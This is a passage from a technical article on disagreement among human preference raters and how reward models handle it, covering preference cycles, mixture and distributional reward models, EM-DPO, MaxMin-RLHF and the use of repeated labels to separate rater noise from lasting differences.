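| Style: typography | 0.119 | 73.3% | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0.001 |
| Description: overall preference | 0.163 | 74.5% | 12 of 80 (15.0%) | above 0.05 |
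| Description: color accuracy | 0.144 | 74.1% | 9 of 80 (11.3%) | 0.028 |
| Description: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 75.0% | 12 of 80 (15.0%) | above 0.05 |
| Description: typography | 0.224 | 76.7% | 5 of 80 (6.2%) | 0.0005 |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 73.9% | 10.7% | – |
| Films | 0.216 | 76.4% | 14.6% | – |
| Photo-style images | 0.302 | 79.0% | 6.0% | – |
| Random rankings | 0 | 68.8% | 21.1% | – |

The average majority for random rankings is 68.8 percent. The paper gives 62.5 percent, which is the share of pairs that split 3 to 2. The higher average makes the designers' majorities look less impressive.

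Tests on tau and on the majorities both rejected random ranking for every criterion, with p-values below one in ten billion. The two measures aren't separate evidence, though, because the vote splits on the six pairs determine the average tau for a prompt. An average tau of 0.15 means that two designers ordered a pair of images the same way only about 58 percent of the time.

All nine criteria had lower cycle rates than random rankings would produce, and the difference was statistically significant for four. The combined results are stronger evidence than any single criterion, with 84 cycles in 720 profiles (11.7 percent) compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this rules out groups of designers with incompatible tastes and leaves a weak shared ranking with individual noise. They therefore recommend training one combined model, such as Bradley-Terry,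 instead of a separate model for each group.

### Why a low rate doesn't establish a shared ranking

The designers' cycle rate is roughly what we would expect if they shared a ranking. In a Mallows model with three options and the designers' average tau, five raters produce a cycle about 3.1 percent of the time, a little under half the random rate of 6.9 percent. The designers produced cycles 11.7 percent of the time, a little over half the random rate of 21.1 percent for four images. The comparison is rough because the model uses three options instead of four and ignores differences between prompts.

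But the sushi data fit about as well. People who rank sushi are presumably reporting what they like to eat, and someone who puts eel above tuna hasn't made a mistake about a true order of sushi. Their cycle rate is only 10.7 percent, and their average tau is close to the designers'. This suggests that a cycle rate well below 21.1 percent doesn't rule out different tastes.

Two opposed groups could also produce the designers' level of agreement. Suppose 70 percent of designers hold one ranking of the four images, 30 percent hold its exact reverse, and nobody errs. The expected tau is then 0.16 and the average majority is 74.6 percent, close to the designers' averages of 0.152 and 74.1 percent across the nine criteria. This extreme version can't be right, because every pair of images for a prompt would split the same way and no cycles would occur. But groups that are less completely opposed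 and make some errors could fit better, so the cycle rate can't rule out opposed groups.

The five-rater example (three abc, two bca) shows the same problem. Its average tau is 0.2 and its average majority is 73 percent, both within the range of the nine criteria. If every prompt produced this profile, the cycle rate would be zero, which by Zhu and colleagues' reasoning would be the best possible evidence against groups.

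More than two groups can also avoid cycles if their preferences are single-peaked. The options then lie on a line, each rater has a favorite point on it, and each likes an option less the farther it lies from that point in either direction. For example, if one rater wants a short answer, another a medium one and a third a long one, the medium answer beats each of the others by 2 to 1.

With an odd number of raters, single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle. If we order the raters by their favorites, the middle rater's favorite is the Condorcet winner. A majority, made up of the middle rater and everyone to the left, prefers it to any option on its right, and the same holds in the other direction. Preferences remain single-peaked after we remove this option, so we can repeat the argument to get a complete majority ranking. Length was the most common apparent cause of disagreement in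 MultiPref, so single-peaked preferences could be fairly common for chatbot answers.

A better way to look for groups in the *TASTE* data is to check which designers agree with each other from prompt to prompt, since the same five people judged every prompt in their half of the study. Two camps would produce high agreement within each camp and low agreement between them. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison and report that one designer in each group of five agreed least with the others. In one group, that designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five style criteria. In the other group, the designer who agreed least was in the most-disagreeing pair on three of the four description criteria. This doesn't look like two camps of similar size, but one dissenter in five may be careless, or may have tastes that a fifth of all designers share.

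The paper reports no cycles within any designer's own choices. If designers judged each pair independently and were right 90 percent of the time, each designer's choices among any three images would form a cycle 9 percent of the time, so a dataset of this size would contain hundreds of cycles. Either the designers had settled views of each set of images, or the procedure removed inconsistent answers, since designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled. If they did have settled views, much of the disagreement between them isn't careless clicking, although a settled view can still be mistaken.

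All these rates are for images, food and films. Measuring a cycle rate for chatbot answers requires at least three answers to the same prompt, with several raters comparing every pair. MultiPref averages only about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

### Cycles make a matching reward impossible

Cycles matter for reward models even if they don't show why raters disagree. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied, some reward agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. The result applies well beyond the Bradley-Terry model, because it requires only that the response most raters prefer gets the higher reward. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any rewards that decrease down that ranking agree with them. Training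 can still fail to find such a reward, as it does when the Bradley-Terry model is fit to the five-rater example.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three raters each rank n responses at random, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches 1 because the responses can be divided into separate sets of three, each of which may form a cycle independently of the others. With three raters, each set has a 1 in 18 chance of forming one. Thirty responses make ten sets, and the chance that at least one set forms a cycle is 44 percent. With 300 responses, it is 99.7 percent. Counting cycles among responses from different sets can only raise these figures.

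The assumption of random rankings is implausible for people comparing answers, because it implies that a correct answer is as likely to come last as first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unrealistic and extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A rater chooses a first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the chance of a cycle has a bound of the same form, with constants that depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

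All raters in the Luce model use the same weights, so this extension does not show that people's preferences conflict. Their pairwise choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so with enough raters the cycles would disappear. The cycles in the theorem appear because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows, so many close comparisons depend on a few votes.

Liu and colleagues' theorems imply that when a few raters compare many responses, their majority preferences will probably contain a cycle. This can happen even when a reward model describes the whole population perfectly, so the theorems don't support the paper's broader conclusion that reward models will probably fail to represent human preferences accurately. Some cycles in a large dataset are therefore unsurprising under either explanation of disagreement, and only their rate can help distinguish the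 two explanations.

A cycle does not always affect the choice of the best response. Three responses can form a cycle while a fourth beats them all. When five people rank four options at random, about a third of the sets of rankings that contain a cycle still have a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

### Models that can represent a cycle

A developer who expects real cycles can replace each response's single score with a list of numbers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. In its simplest form, each response has two numbers, x and y. The log-odds that a rater prefers response i to response j are xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ, and swapping the two responses reverses the sign. If y is 1 for every response, this becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

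The model can represent a cycle by placing three responses evenly around a circle centered on zero, with x and y as their coordinates. Each response then beats the next one around the circle by the same margin. A radius of about 0.89 gives each of these preferences a probability of two thirds, matching the cycle among abc, bca and cab. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It also processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together must process every pair.

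Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicts cyclic preferences with nearly perfect accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry model does no better than guessing. They made the test dataset themselves, so the result shows that the model can learn cycles but not that human raters often produce them. Their model also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. A cycle has no best response, so even with a perfect model of it, the developer still needs a rule for choosing one.

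Comparing two options jointly may help even when cycles are uncommon. Zhu and colleagues trained small models on the designers' choices. A model that took both images as input together predicted 61.1 percent of held-out majority choices, and one that scored each image separately predicted 58.3 percent. Almost all the gain came from pairs on which the designers split 3 to 2, and accuracy on unanimous pairs fell slightly. The joint model may have learned preferences that no set of scores can represent, or it may have used the small dataset better. The gain nearly disappeared when they also added the criterion to the prompt, so it may not be reliable.

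### Cycles in a language model's own choices

Language models can also produce cycles, which matters when developers use them as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare three language models' responses to the same instructions. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent with any ranking on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

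Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether a single model's inconsistent choices are noise around one ranking or come from several rankings. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items many times, varying the wording of the prompts and the order of the items. Depending on the set, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life.

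Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a should beat c at least as often as a beats b, and at least as often as b beats c. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds whenever choices come from fixed scores plus independent noise from the same distribution for every item. The five-rater example has no cycle but fails this test, because all five raters prefer b to c and only three prefer a to c. The test can detect some mixtures of rater groups that a cycle count misses. Raters who share a ranking can also fail it if they find some options harder to judge than others.

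Nearly all combinations of model and task violated the condition more than noise around a single ranking could explain, even with prompt wording and item order held fixed. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, in which each answer comes from one of them or from a random guess. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and cities.

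Failing the test doesn't by itself show that there are several rankings. Google's Gemma 4 31B failed it on the runaway-car task, but the best-fitting mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking. The same thing happened with three models on half-lives. Some of these failures could come from unequal noise, or from the test's use of Borda scores in place of the unknown true scores.

Needing several rankings to fit the answers also doesn't imply several sets of values, because systematic errors about a single true order can have the same effect. City populations have a correct order, yet four of the seven language models needed more than one ranking to fit their answers. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, but the one with the most weight put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. The mixture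 model can't separate such errors from differences in values.

They fitted the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. One ranking, which favors children and pregnant women, accounted for 59 percent of comparisons. Another, which favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law, often over children and pregnant women, accounted for 26 percent. The remaining 15 percent followed a third ranking. These dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so different values are a more natural explanation here than for the cities. But the model assigns comparisons, not people, to rankings, so the 26 percent could come from a consistent minority or from many people who sometimes choose that way.

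## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels pooled in one dataset

A mixture model can find several rankings in a set of labels without showing where they came from, but in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset we know the cause of one conflict. Raters chose the more helpful and honest of two responses for half of the comparisons, and the more harmless one for the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the question each rater answered, so its training labels can contradict each other even when the raters would agree on either question.

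### One reward for two questions

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the model trained on helpfulness labels matched the raters' choices 72.6 percent of the time, the model trained on harmlessness labels 49.5 percent, and the pooled model 68.2 percent.

The 49.5 percent agreement suggests that the two criteria are almost unrelated on these comparisons, not opposed. A model that reversed every judgment of the helpfulness model would agree with the raters only 27.4 percent of the time. This is probably why the loss from pooling is just 4.4 points. The criteria conflict mainly over requests for something harmful, where a fuller answer is more helpful and less harmless. The conversation may also partly indicate which criterion the rater applied, since a request for a pasta recipe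 is more likely to come from the helpfulness half. The loss would probably be larger if raters had applied both criteria to the same conversations.

### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. It predicts the chance that a rater prefers a to b as the chance that a score drawn from a's distribution is higher than one drawn from b's. In the mean-and-variance version, each distribution is normal, with its own mean and variance. In the categorical version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, and a tie between the drawn scores counts as half a win. The spread represents whatever affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, so collecting more labels doesn't shrink it to zero.

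The categorical version can fit the five-rater example (three abc, two bca) exactly, which no single set of scores can do. With possible scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, c always scores 1, b always scores 2, and a scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The spread in a's score correctly marks it as the option that divides the raters. But the same distributions would also fit five raters who agree about b and c and find option a very hard to judge.

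The average scores are also partly arbitrary. In this fit, b averages 2 and a averages 1.8. If we added a fifth possible score of 4 and used it for a in place of 3, the fit to the labels would still be perfect, but a's average would rise to 2.4, putting it first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the explained variance, r², to measure how much the missing information matters across a dataset. It is the variance of the average scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a single response's score distribution. It is 1 if every response has a single fixed score, and it falls as each response's scores spread out. For the four-score fit to the five raters, r² is only 0.21.

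| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowers r² in both versions, so the method does detect the conflict between the two questions. However, the categorical model has an r² of 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone, the same as the mean-and-variance model has on the pooled labels, so a value of 0.53 doesn't show that a dataset mixes two criteria. Ordinary mistakes by raters also lower r². Siththaranjan and colleagues could interpret the drop because they had the separate halves to compare with, which a developer who never recorded the criterion would not have.

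On the pooled data, the mean-and-variance model matched 68.4 percent of helpfulness labels and the categorical model 66.2 percent, so estimating distributions lowered accuracy little, if at all. Judging responses by the low end of their distributions made the reward models less likely to score harmful ones higher.

These results date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests were less encouraging. On MultiPref, an earlier mean-and-variance method of this kind was only slightly better than chance at identifying the pairs on which raters disagreed. Fang and colleagues point out that such labels can't determine how large the spreads are. This is less of a problem for r², because doubling every average and every spread leaves the ratio unchanged.

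### Different populations with the same win rates

If nobody recorded the question or the rater, and each rater supplies only one pairwise label, it is impossible in general to separate the rankings, however many labels there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assuming that raters have linear rewards and follow the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if half the raters have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if all the raters had weights of zero and chose at random.

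The problem doesn't depend on errors. The table compares two populations whose members report their rankings perfectly with one whose members guess.

| Data collected | Half abc, half cba | Half bac, half cab | Everyone guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per rater | Every pair splits 50–50 | Every pair splits 50–50 | Every pair splits 50–50 |
| Each rater's favorite of the three | a 50%, c 50% | b 50%, c 50% | One third each |
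| Labels on a–b and b–c from the same rater | Those who prefer a to b also prefer b to c | Those who prefer a to b prefer c to b | No relation |
| The same pair judged twice by one rater | Always the same answer | Always the same answer | Different answers half the time |

The first two populations share no ranking, yet their anonymous labels are identical. Either of the next two kinds of data would distinguish them. Having the same rater judge a pair twice would distinguish both populations from the guessers, but not from each other.

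Asking for a favorite of three adds the least work of these changes, because each rater still answers only one question. If rankings are error-free, combining these answers with pairwise labels from other people can recover the share of raters with each ranking. Anyone who prefers b to c either puts b first or ranks the options abc, so the share with the ranking abc is the share who prefer b to c minus the share who put b first. For the five raters this is 100 − 40 = 60 percent, which matches their actual rankings, and the shares for the other five rankings can be found the same way.

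With four options, raters' favorites no longer always determine the mix of rankings they hold. A group split evenly between the rankings abcd and badc picks the same favorites, in the same proportions, from every set of options as a group split evenly between abdc and bacd. Collecting each rater's full ranking would distinguish the two groups. Some developers already collect such rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but they can no longer make this distinction if they later treat the resulting pairs as unrelated labels.

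Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from econometrics that allows for errors in raters' choices. If raters choose from at least three responses and follow the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry model, enough choices determine the whole distribution of weights in the population. Suppose half the raters score three responses 3, 0 and −3, and the other half score them −3, 0 and 3. Raters will then choose the middle response 4.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if everyone guesses. In both cases, the pairwise labels split evenly for every pair of responses.

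The theorem also requires that the responses vary enough in their features and that the responses shown to a rater don't depend on that rater's preferences. The second condition could easily fail when users write their own prompts. The theorem takes the pattern of errors as given, so if raters err differently, the method may attribute their errors to groups that don't exist.

### Sorting raters into groups

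Knowing which labels came from the same rater also helps. A developer would need at least as many varied comparisons from a rater as there are features to determine that rater's weights exactly, which could mean thousands. Sorting raters into a few groups takes far fewer comparisons per rater. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by adapting direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores each response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training, and fits those scores to the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula.

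Their version, EM-DPO, uses expectation-maximization, a standard method for data from unknown groups. It trains one copy of the language model for each supposed group. It then estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, based on how probable the rater's labels are under each copy and on the groups' estimated sizes. Next, it retrains each copy on all the labels, weighting each label by the probability that its rater belongs to that copy's group. It repeats these last two steps until the groups stabilize.

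Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of a rater's labels has probability 0.7 under the first group's copy and 0.4 under the second's. The probability that the rater belongs to the first group is 64 percent after one label. It rises to 94 percent after five, because 0.7⁵ is about 16 times 0.4⁵.

In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions according to their country's polling results. Compared with a single DPO model, EM-DPO raised accuracy from 68.1 to 71.0 percent for Britain, the smallest group, and from 75.4 to 76.7 percent for Pakistan, but lowered it slightly for Indonesia and Mexico. These gains are small for a method that trains several models, though this may be because people in the four countries agree on many of the questions.

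The other experiment used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per rater. The table gives each personality's accuracy.

| Personality | One DPO model | EM-DPO, choices from two | EM-DPO, choices from three | Separate models, groups known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Opposite of the first | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
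| Third | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Choices from three options helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts. But they closed only about a quarter of the gap between a single model and separate models for known groups, and the third personality did slightly worse. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the large supply of data that the models for known groups had. In practice, recording the criterion or the group seems much more useful than trying to infer it later.

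### The case against a single reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single reward can't represent the preferences of a diverse population. When developers pool labels, the share of raters who prefer a response is an average of the groups' shares, weighted by group size, and the reward model fits this average. The paper proves a lower bound on the difference between the fitted reward and a group's own reward. This bound grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences become more distinctive. A language model trained on the fitted reward then falls short of the best model for that group.

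They illustrated this by training a reward model on different mixtures of labels from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. The last column of the table weights each group's accuracy by the group's size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
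| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

With a 10 to 1 mixture, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance, but its weighted accuracy is about the same as with equal groups. A developer who tests a reward model on data with the same mixture of raters and looks only at overall accuracy would not see the problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters into groups, again with expectation-maximization, and train a reward model for each group. They then train one language model by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest average reward and improving the model for that group. In their experiments, four rounds of sorting put every simulated rater in the correct group. For three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 60, 56 and 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 to 46 percent when a single reward was trained on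 a 10 to 1 mixture. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts and GPT-4's judgments, but the direction was the same for all three pairs.

The theorem is a weaker objection to a single reward than the paper's term "impossibility" suggests. Any single language model, including one trained by the max-min method, will usually serve a distinctive group less well than a model made just for that group. A developer who has to release one model still has to weigh the groups against each other, and the theorem doesn't show how. The experiments are better evidence against a single reward, because they show how badly ordinary pooling can serve a minority.

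Sometimes raters' preferences differ but barely conflict. In a smaller experiment, 80 percent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so one model could satisfy both. The max-min method produced short positive reviews, but a single reward trained on the pooled labels produced long positive ones.

Another weakness of the max-min rule is that it needs a common scale to find the worst-off group, and pairwise labels don't provide one. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it could stop that group from ever having the lowest reward. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret, the difference between the reward a group would get from its own best model and the reward it gets from the shared one. A constant added to the group's scores cancels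 out in this difference. Their method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 in the polling experiment and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment. Regret still isn't fully comparable between groups, because more consistent raters get larger differences in score.

### Repeated comparisons and average utility

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a case where, as in the Pell Grant example, pooled labels favor the response with the lower average utility. All users value the first of two responses at 0.5. Ninety percent slightly prefer the second, valuing it at 1, but the other 10 percent find it offensive and value it at −10. The pooled labels favor the second response by 56 to 44, even though its average utility is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

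Labels separated by group would show a mild 62 to 38 preference in the majority and almost total rejection in the minority. But measuring the strength of that rejection from choices alone is impractical, because with a difference of 10.5, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the minority would choose the offensive response only about once in 36,000 comparisons.

Aiyer and Shao (October 2026) avoid such extremes by limiting utilities to between 0 and 1. They don't assume that users fall into groups, so every user can have different utilities for every task. They derive a logarithmic bound on the number of repeated comparisons needed per user and task by analyzing what can be learned from a few repeats.

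In Gölz and colleagues' population at β = 5, about 20 percent of users strongly prefer x, the rest slightly prefer any other option, and x wins half its comparisons. In a hypothetical reverse population, 20 percent strongly dislike x and 80 percent slightly prefer it. One label per user can't distinguish the two populations, because both give a 50–50 split. Two labels per user can't either, because in each population x wins both comparisons for 31 percent of users and loses both for 31 percent. Three labels per user can, because x wins all three for 23.8 percent of users and loses all three for 19.3 percent in the first population, and these figures swap in the second.

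If p is the probability that a user prefers one option, d repeated labels reveal only the population averages of p, p², up to pᵈ. Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that match on all these averages but have opposite orders of average utility, so no fixed number of repeats can determine that order for every population. But the difference in average utility that can go undetected shrinks exponentially as d grows, which explains the logarithm.

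Their methods use the fact that a user's difference in utility equals 1/β times the sum of (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k over k = 1, 2, 3, …. Since pᵏ is the probability of winning k comparisons in a row, streaks of wins and losses can be used to estimate each term. Stopping after d comparisons leaves out the later terms, which are small if d is large enough.

The constant multiplying the logarithm can be large. For two of Aiyer and Shao's methods, keeping their bound on the error from the missing terms below 0.01 takes 12 comparisons per user and task if β = 1, but about 400 if β = 5. Users are more consistent at higher β, so they rarely produce the exceptions that show how strong a preference is. One of the two methods draws the number of comparisons at random for each user and gives extra weight to long series. In simulations it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons, so most users answered only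 once or twice, but a few had to answer many times.

*The Sign Estimator*, presented at ICML the same year, also tries to correct the influence of weak preferences on pooled labels. Aiyer and Shao note that this approach assumes some symmetry in how users' utilities differ. A population like the one above, where a small group cares a lot and a large group cares a little, is unlikely to have that symmetry.

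### Whether raters repeat their own labels

Repeated labels can also show how much disagreement comes from raters who would answer differently on another day. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the disagreement due to lasting differences between raters equals the chance that two different raters disagree about a pair, minus the chance that one rater gives different answers when asked twice.

The rule separates three explanations of a 60 to 40 split that can't be told apart from anonymous labels. Under all three, two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time. If everyone prefers a and errs 40 percent of the time, a rater's own two answers also differ 48 percent of the time, so there is no lasting disagreement. If 60 percent prefer a and nobody errs, a rater's own answers never differ, so all 48 points are lasting disagreement. If 70 percent prefer a and everyone misreports a quarter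 of the time, a rater's own answers differ 37.5 percent of the time, which leaves 10.5 points of lasting disagreement.

The subtraction also works for averages over many pairs. A developer would need only two labels from one rater and one from another on each pair, far fewer per pair than studying a single pair takes. Repeated labels from the same rater can't distinguish careless guessing from a forced choice between two equally good responses, but Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain or call a tie does distinguish them.

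Few studies of preference labels include such repeats. The 68 percent self-consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes from ten participants who returned after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. It is slightly lower than the 72 percent agreement between different labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. If both figures described the same pairs, none of the disagreement between labelers would need to be explained by lasting differences between them. But the tasks were very different, and sampling error alone gives the first figure a range of about 57 to 79 percent. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of them may have changed from a preference to a tie rather than reversed their choice. Because of the inconsistency, the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences.

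Raters seem more consistent when they have written criteria. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) reports that raters who compared descriptions of cause and effect in a text were consistent with themselves 90.5 percent of the time. The reported agreement levels fit a panel of seven who were unanimous on half of the samples and split 6 to 1, 5 to 2 or 4 to 3 on the rest. Two random members of such a panel would agree about 79 percent of the time. If the self-consistency figure comes from repeating similar comparisons, lasting differences between raters account for a little over half of the disagreement.

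That share is surprisingly large for a task with detailed instructions and little room for personal taste. The raters may have settled on different readings of the guidelines and then applied them consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a similar pattern for judgments of how alike two responses are. Raters gave stable answers when they saw a pair again after a long delay, but different raters' judgments of overall similarity correlated at only 0.467.

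The raters in that study saw the repeated pairs in reversed order. This is useful because a rater who always picks the response on the left would otherwise seem perfectly consistent, and MultiPref's raters did favor one position. But reversing the order doesn't expose every lasting mistake. A rater who believes a false claim will prefer the same wrong answer each time, and the subtraction will count the resulting disagreement as a lasting difference between raters.
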